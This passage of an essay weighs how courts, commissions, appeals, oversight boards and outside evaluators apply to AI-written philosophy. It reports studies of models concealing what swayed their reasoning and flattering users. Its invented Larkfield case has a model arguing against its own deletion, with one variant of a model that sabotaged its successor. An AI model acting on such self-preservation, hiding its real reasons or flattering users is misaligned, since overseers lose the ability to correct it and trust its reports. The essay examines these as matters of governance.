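Carlsmith also thinks that making AI safe requires less philosophy than others claim. An AI system doesn't need a subtle theory to know that it should not kill people or lie about its motives, and when it is unsure it can often ask. He would first build systems that are safe in these obvious ways, then use them to work on the finer questions.

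He acknowledges that humans do not all reflect in the same way, which would be a difficulty for a commission. After long thought, a Catholic and a utilitarian could endorse different ways of extending "respect for persons" to a twenty-day embryo. An AI system that reasons exactly as one of them would on reflection gives the minister advice that was already available from an able Catholic or utilitarian.

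### Dai's worry about appearances

Wei Dai worries about a period in which AI systems seem to improve at philosophy more than they really do. While almost nobody trusts them with philosophy, their mistakes do limited harm. If they came to seem much better, many more people would rely on them and would be hard to dissuade. Partial progress could therefore be dangerous in a way that Carlsmith's step-by-step approach doesn't fully address.

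Dai also suspects that training a model to serve people could damage its philosophy. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so a careful thinker should be unsure whether serving human wishes is always right. Training might teach a model to suppress or hide that doubt. One possible solution is to use separate systems for doing philosophy and for acting on people's behalf. Dai's argument is speculative, but it has a familiar parallel in human institutions, where a commissioner appointed to support a policy can lose her doubts about it.

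### Whether the reasons are the real ones

A reader of AI-written philosophy would like to know whether the argument on the page produced the conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate that the reasoning was more candid.

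Those models are old, but the result resembles what Spamann and Klöhn found among federal judges, whose opinions never mentioned the facts about the defendant that seem to have swayed them. On this evidence, AI systems may be no worse than judges at giving their real reasons. They are also much easier to test, since a researcher can remove the hint and ask the same question again, which nobody can do with a judge who has already read the file.

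Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that a model's written reasoning reveals far more when the task is too hard to do without it, as when the model has to write out the steps of a long calculation. This probably doesn't help much with ethics. A model can say yes or no to euthanasia without writing out any reasoning, so its three thousand words of argument might have contributed nothing to the answer.

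### Advice that people like

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But in four studies with 2,604 participants, published the same year, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision still expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

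The results are consistent if people like the advice but dislike the AI label. That would give an institution a reason to hide the label, which is a bad idea. It would also mean that neither result measures whether the advice is good.

People may also follow AI advice even if they distrust it in general. In an experiment that Margarita Leib and colleagues published in 2024, participants could earn more by lying about the roll of a die. Advice that encouraged lying made them lie more, whether a person or an AI system had written it, and telling them the source made no difference.

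Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering advice as better and were more willing to use the model again. Colleagues may notice when a hospital ethicist tells people what they want to hear, but a model can flatter millions of people in private.

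### A more legalistic judge

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o the same war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), they report that the model did roughly the opposite of the judges. It followed the precedent and was unaffected by whether the defendant was described sympathetically, and no change to its instructions made it behave like the judges. In a 2026 follow-up, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time in a case about which state's law governed a car accident, while federal judges had done so about half the time.

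The models did better by the law's standard. But running one model repeatedly is more like asking one judge many times than asking thirty judges, so the perfect score is weaker evidence about other cases than it seems. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi also found in 2025 that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation could change considerably with the wording.

The implications for ethics are even less clear. Quinlan's case had no close precedent for a model to follow. Sympathy for a woman screaming through dialysis may also be something an ethics committee ought to take into account, whereas sympathy for the defendant was legally irrelevant in the war-crimes appeal. Someone who agrees with Warnock about sentiment would think that an adviser immune to sympathy was missing part of the evidence.

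### More argument than anyone can read

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that investigates sources, develops arguments and examines objections in order to answer philosophical questions quickly enough for people making decisions. It already uses about two billion tokens (pieces of text slightly shorter than a word) a day, or very roughly 1.5 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, so reading one day's processing in a day would take about 12,500 people. Nobody could check all of it, though most of it is intermediate work that doesn't need to be read.

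Pensatura records each argument's premises and how they are meant to support its conclusion. It uses the proof-checking language Lean on arguments that it can formalise, but Lean cannot check whether premises about right and wrong are true.

Strohmaier sees the volume of AI-written philosophy as an advantage, because a question in one part of philosophy often depends on answers in several others, and an AI system can follow up thousands of these connections. That would help a commission find every serious objection to its draft, but it would also let someone overwhelm the commission with many small objections, each of which a person would have to answer.

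The sheer number of claims can also persuade people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and found that the models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

A large set of arguments can be less varied than it looks. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares the structure of human and AI-written opinion pieces. In the AI-written pieces, 5.8% of three-paragraph runs consisted of a claim, a supporting paragraph and then a proposal, compared with 1.6% in the human ones. People more often spent several paragraphs developing the same point.

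### Nothing of its own to lose

Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) sets out Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that authorship is itself evidence. Readers have more reason to take an article seriously if a respected colleague chose its words than if a model generated the text and the colleague merely approved it. A model could perhaps earn a reputation too, but its developer may replace it within months, and the next version might not deserve the same trust.

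An author also has to answer for the work. Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, reports an email from an AI agent called Clips, which had produced an essay for the AI philosophy competition but could not enter it because every entry needed a human custodian with a real name, and nobody it had asked would agree. Weinberg wondered whether the email was a prank. Whether or not it was, the rule gives the organisers a person to hold responsible for each entry.

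Courts can hold lawyers responsible for errors that an AI system introduces into their filings. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case because a filing cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. She could not have punished ChatGPT, and the threat of punishment would not have made its output more reliable.

An AI adviser has no career to protect, which should free it from some pressures. It can't lose its seat, as Elizabeth Blackburn did after she dissented on cloning. But the company that runs it has customers, investors and governments to please, and can change the adviser's opinions directly. In May 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said that an unauthorised change to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, had made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed because the remarks were out of place.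 They would have been much less likely to notice if a change had made a model slightly more willing to approve of embryo research.

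## Which safeguards carry over to AI-written philosophy

An invented case shows how the human tools might cope with an argument whose author and reader both have something at stake. A company called Larkfield retires its AI models after about a year and deletes their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It asks one of its models to review company policy, and receives 140 pages arguing that Larkfield should treat models' stated wishes about being deleted as morally binding. The argument runs roughly as follows:

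1. If a being has stable preferences about its own future, others ought to respect them, whether or not the being is conscious.
2. Some models have stable preferences about being deleted.
3. What a model says is the best evidence of what it prefers.
4. Larkfield has no reason strong enough to override such a preference.
5. So Larkfield must do what a model says it wants about its own deletion.

Nobody at Larkfield can find a bad step in the argument or be confident that it has none, so the company puts it through a procedure borrowed from courts and commissions.

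### Who decides

Larkfield appoints five people from outside the company and agrees in writing to follow their ruling. This gives governance authority to the panel, not the model. Without the panel, an engineer who found the argument convincing might quietly stop deleting models, or a manager might ignore it because storing the models is a nuisance, and neither would have to answer for the choice.

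The panel's right to decide does not help expose a bad argument, and members who adopt the conclusion because the model seems clever have let the model decide for them. The panel also gets its authority from one of the interested parties, whereas a court gets its authority from a public that can change the law. Nobody represents the models. Larkfield could appoint someone to do so, but that person would first have to decide what is good for a model, which is much of what the dispute is about.

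### Reasons that have to fit the next case

The members are inclined to rule that "a model's stable wishes about its own future deserve respect". Before they see any further cases, they have to write out their reasons themselves and sign them. They then apply the reasons to four cases that outsiders have chosen and kept secret:

- A model consistently asks Larkfield to delete it.
- A model wants to keep running, at great expense, and says that storage is no better than deletion.
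- A model that tried to sabotage its successor wants to survive.
- Larkfield has trained a model to say that it doesn't mind being deleted.

The last case is the most serious problem for the rule that only stated wishes count, because Larkfield could do whatever it likes by training its models to agree. The panel could exclude wishes that came from training, but all of a model's stated wishes come from its training, so the members would have to explain which kinds of training count as tampering. They are in the same position as the dialysis committee when it met its second patient.

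Test cases show when a reason is too broad, but they don't show when a panel makes the same mistake in every case. For example, if only conscious beings matter morally, a panel that respects the wishes of unconscious models in all four cases is wrong each time, even though its answers are consistent.

Schauer's account implies that written reasons restrain a court partly because the same court has to stand by them in later cases. A model can produce a plausible exception for every awkward case in seconds, and its successor isn't bound by any of them. This is why the outsiders keep the cases secret and the members write the reasons. Counting the exceptions also helps, because if the panel needs a new one for each of the four cases, its principle gives little guidance.

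### A paid opponent

Larkfield pays a philosopher to write the best case against the argument, no longer than the argument itself, and lets her question the model. She asks about deletion in fifty ways. The model's answers express a wish to survive when the question mentions death, but indifference when it mentions archiving. This discrepancy casts doubt on the second premise, and she can show it without a theory of moral status.

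An opponent can find false facts and missing objections, but she will probably miss any mistake she shares with the model. A second model could search for objections faster, though different models' opinions seem less independent than those of human philosophers.

The human setting also depends on the two sides being fairly well matched and the judge being able to follow both. Larkfield's model may argue better than the philosopher. The company could test for this by having them swap sides and giving the new briefs to a second panel. If both panels favour whichever conclusion the model defends, they are responding to the writer's skill. One pair of panels could do this by chance, so Larkfield would have to repeat the test on many questions. Courts can't easily run such a test on lawyers, but Larkfield can have its model argue either side as many times as the test requires.

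### Four votes to one

The panel votes four to one to stop deleting models for now. The dissenter writes that a model's words about deletion are no evidence of a preference, because the model talks that way only as a result of how much people have written about death. Her dissent shows that she rejects the third premise, which researchers can investigate by looking at how training changes the model's answers. It also prevents Larkfield from announcing a unanimous verdict, but it can't reveal anything all five members overlooked.

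A human dissent is informative partly because its author has something to lose by dissenting, whereas a model will write a dissent from any ruling on request. So instead of having models dissent, as some people would want, Larkfield could more usefully report how often the model reaches the opposite conclusion when it starts afresh. If it does so in 35 runs out of 100, readers should know that, although the figure only measures how variable the model is and doesn't show which runs were right.

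### An appeal on named grounds

Three other outsiders can send the ruling back but can't replace it. They consider only five complaints: that someone hid an interest, that the ruling contradicts itself, that the panel left a written objection unanswered, that a factual claim is false, or that the record of how the model produced its argument is incomplete.

The last complaint succeeds because the record omits that an employee who dislikes deleting models ran the request forty times and forwarded the most persuasive answer. Anyone can see what is wrong with that, as anyone could with Lord Hoffmann's tie to Amnesty International. The appeal would not have helped if the panel had followed every rule and still reached the wrong conclusion.

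Appeals processes designed for humans also depend on objections taking a fair amount of effort to write. A model could submit ten thousand overnight, so Larkfield accepts a limited number, each signed by a person who takes responsibility for it.

### Two years, with nothing deleted

After correcting the record, the panel rules that Larkfield must store the weights of every retired model for two years but need not run them. The policy will lapse unless a new panel renews it. The members avoid calling models' wishes binding, because a promise would be harder to take back than a storage policy.

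As the earlier loss calculation implies, the new panel's review will be much more useful if researchers have learned by then whether models have preferences. The review can't undo harm that happens in the meantime. Thieves might steal a dangerous model that Larkfield would otherwise have deleted, and nobody could recall the copies. The model that asked to be deleted also stays in storage despite its request. The panel assumes that being stored unused can't hurt it, which is the sort of assumption Justice Brennan attacked in Nancy Cruzan's case.

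The review could also be circular, because by 2028 the new panel may consult models that Larkfield has trained on the first panel's ruling. Any output that supports the ruling may only be repeating it.

### Tool by tool

| Human tool | Does it carry over? | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| A body with the right to decide | Yes | People can keep a model's argument as advice, however good it is |
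| Deference to a moral expert | No | No model has a moral track record that outsiders can check |
| Agreement among advisers | Not if the advisers are models | Their errors are too closely related |
| Written reasons | If changed | Human members write them, and outsiders choose secret test cases |
| An opposing brief | If changed | Equal limits on length, with the authors sometimes swapping sides |
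| Recorded dissent | Yes for people, no for models | A model's dissent costs nothing |
| Appeal on named faults | If changed | A full record of instructions and drafts, and signed objections |
| A fixed term with no irreversible step | Yes | The ruling should cover actions and avoid permanent promises |

The safeguards that limit the effects of a bad argument can be used unchanged, but those meant to detect one need more work because they relied on human authors being slow, few in number and answerable for what they wrote.

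### Meta's Oversight Board

Larkfield's panel resembles a real body, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta is legally committed to carrying out the board's rulings on particular posts but may disregard its recommendations on wider policy, according to eNCA's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work*. Meta must still answer each recommendation publicly within sixty days.

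The Oversight Board is better protected than a panel that a company could dismiss at will. Its *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* explains that members serve fixed terms, that an irrevocable trust holds the money, and that Meta can't withdraw committed funds over a decision it dislikes. But Meta still chooses whether to add more, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that it has agreed to do so through 2028.

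The Board's reasons sometimes affect posts other than the one it reviewed. In a case from the Iranian protests of 2022, it held that "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei", was being used to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta then allowed the slogan in other posts about the protests. These wider effects matter because the Board can examine so few posts. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals.

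The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) shows what had become of its policy recommendations by 18 August 2025:

| Outcome | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this, or already did, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
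| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

These add up to 315, two short of the 317 recommendations the Board had made. Published information therefore confirmed that Meta had fully implemented 19% of the recommendations and at least partly implemented 34%. The report's headline figure is 74%, which includes work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. The true rate may well be higher than 34%, since Meta can make changes without publishing proof, but outsiders can't confirm those changes.

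Compliance also shows only that Meta took the advice. Nobody can read off from the table whether the slogan should have stayed up.

### A constitution that gives reasons

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution*, the company's announcement, says the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes matters. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic chose this priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

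This would settle part of the Larkfield case, because a model that followed the constitution could argue against its own deletion but would have to leave the decision to people. The reason for this rule would no longer hold if researchers could one day show that a model's values were sound, and Anthropic would then have to find another reason or relax the rule.

Anthropic uses the constitution to train Claude, so if Claude finds the constitution's explanations convincing, that is very weak evidence that they are good.

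Critics have asked for firmer commitments. Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, calls Claude's constitution "heartening, earnest and deeply alarming". Nossel sits on Meta's Oversight Board, and so has experience of oversight but may also favour that model of it. A commentary from the University of Oxford (2026) expresses regret that the constitution no longer refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as the 2023 version did. A list of rights would give critics something definite to hold Anthropic to, but, like Norway's list of values, it would not decide hard cases by itself.

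Other proposals focus on who would apply the rules. Marginal Revolution's *My recent visit to Anthropic* (2026) recommends borrowing more from case law and having a final board of human adjudicators that works like an independent judiciary. It also suggests asking a panel of AI systems with different prompts whether Claude is following its constitution, though different prompts would not remove errors that the systems share. A proposal on The Living Library would have AI companies set up internal courts whose rulings form a kind of common law, and rates this far above Meta's Oversight Board. Accumulated rulings would help with a second or third Larkfield case. But an internal court would need something like the Board's legal trust and fixed terms, or its judges would depend on the company whose rules they interpret.

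### Outside evaluators

Some of Larkfield's premises are factual, and a few outsiders can now check factual claims inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety information because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

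The terms for METR, Transluce and Apollo differ a good deal. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, sets out METR's terms at Anthropic. Transluce gives its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
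|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk team | Six weeks, with selected models and tests | Four months, within an agreed scope |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require cuts in set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request cuts; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request cuts; staff remarks need its confirmation or independent evidence |
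| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | What access it had, and whether the cuts were justified | What OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions | How cuts and refusals affected the conclusions |

A reviewer's right to describe the limits on what it can publish serves some of the same purposes as a dissent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Readers can't check those conclusions against the missing evidence, but they know it is missing. Without the disclosure, they might have thought the published evidence was complete.

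METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An earlier review resembles a concurrence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or cut anything. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. 春夏冬 reports that they accepted Anthropic's view that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. More capable models would therefore remove the reviewers' reason for reassurance but might leave Anthropic's intact.

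OpenAI's arrangement is already in dispute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot, and Apollo has used that right early. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the access too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

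Evaluators like these could help Larkfield's panel with the second and third premises. Apollo plans to examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, and someone could similarly examine whether training rewarded a model for saying it wants to survive. None of the agreements gives evaluators the task of deciding whether such a wish would matter morally.

### Authority that nobody has earned

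The strongest objection to Larkfield's procedure is that it could make people trust a conclusion that nobody understands. If the model's 140 pages had been published without it, most readers would have treated them as machine output. Once an independent panel has heard an opponent and printed a dissent, and its decision has survived an appeal, readers will assume that somebody worked out whether the argument was sound.

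Suppose half of all such arguments are sound, and the procedure approves 60% of the sound ones and 45% of the unsound ones. An approved argument is then sound with probability 0.60/(0.60 + 0.45), or about 57%, a small improvement on 50%. If the public takes approval to mean a 90% chance of soundness, the procedure has left people further from the truth than they were before, even though it caught some bad arguments.

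Larkfield could publish a warning with its ruling, but warnings tend to be dropped when a finding is repeated. The Oversight Board's annual report states what its 74% figure includes, but the Board's five-year report says simply that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations, and MediaPost repeats that figure.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a similar complaint about a real arrangement. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, so presenting it as a check "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". METR's later reports weaken the charge, because a body that existed only to reassure people would hardly have announced that most of its best evidence was missing. But Gyges is right about the authority, since Anthropic can carry on even if METR says that a warning threshold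 may have been crossed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. This might eventually answer part of the complaint.

Despite this objection, someone has to decide, just as the New Jersey judges had to rule on respirators without waiting for philosophers to agree. When Larkfield retires a model, it either deletes the weights or keeps them, and refusing to consider the argument amounts to continuing to delete them. If the panel doesn't decide, a manager will, probably in private and without giving reasons.

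This is a good reason to have a procedure, but it justifies only the decision that can't wait. Larkfield has to decide what to do with the weights, but it doesn't have to announce whether models' wishes are morally binding, and the storage policy removes most of the pressure to do so. The panel could also state its uncertainty in the ruling itself, where it is harder to drop than in a separate warning: "Larkfield will keep these weights until December 2028 because we do not know whether the argument is sound."
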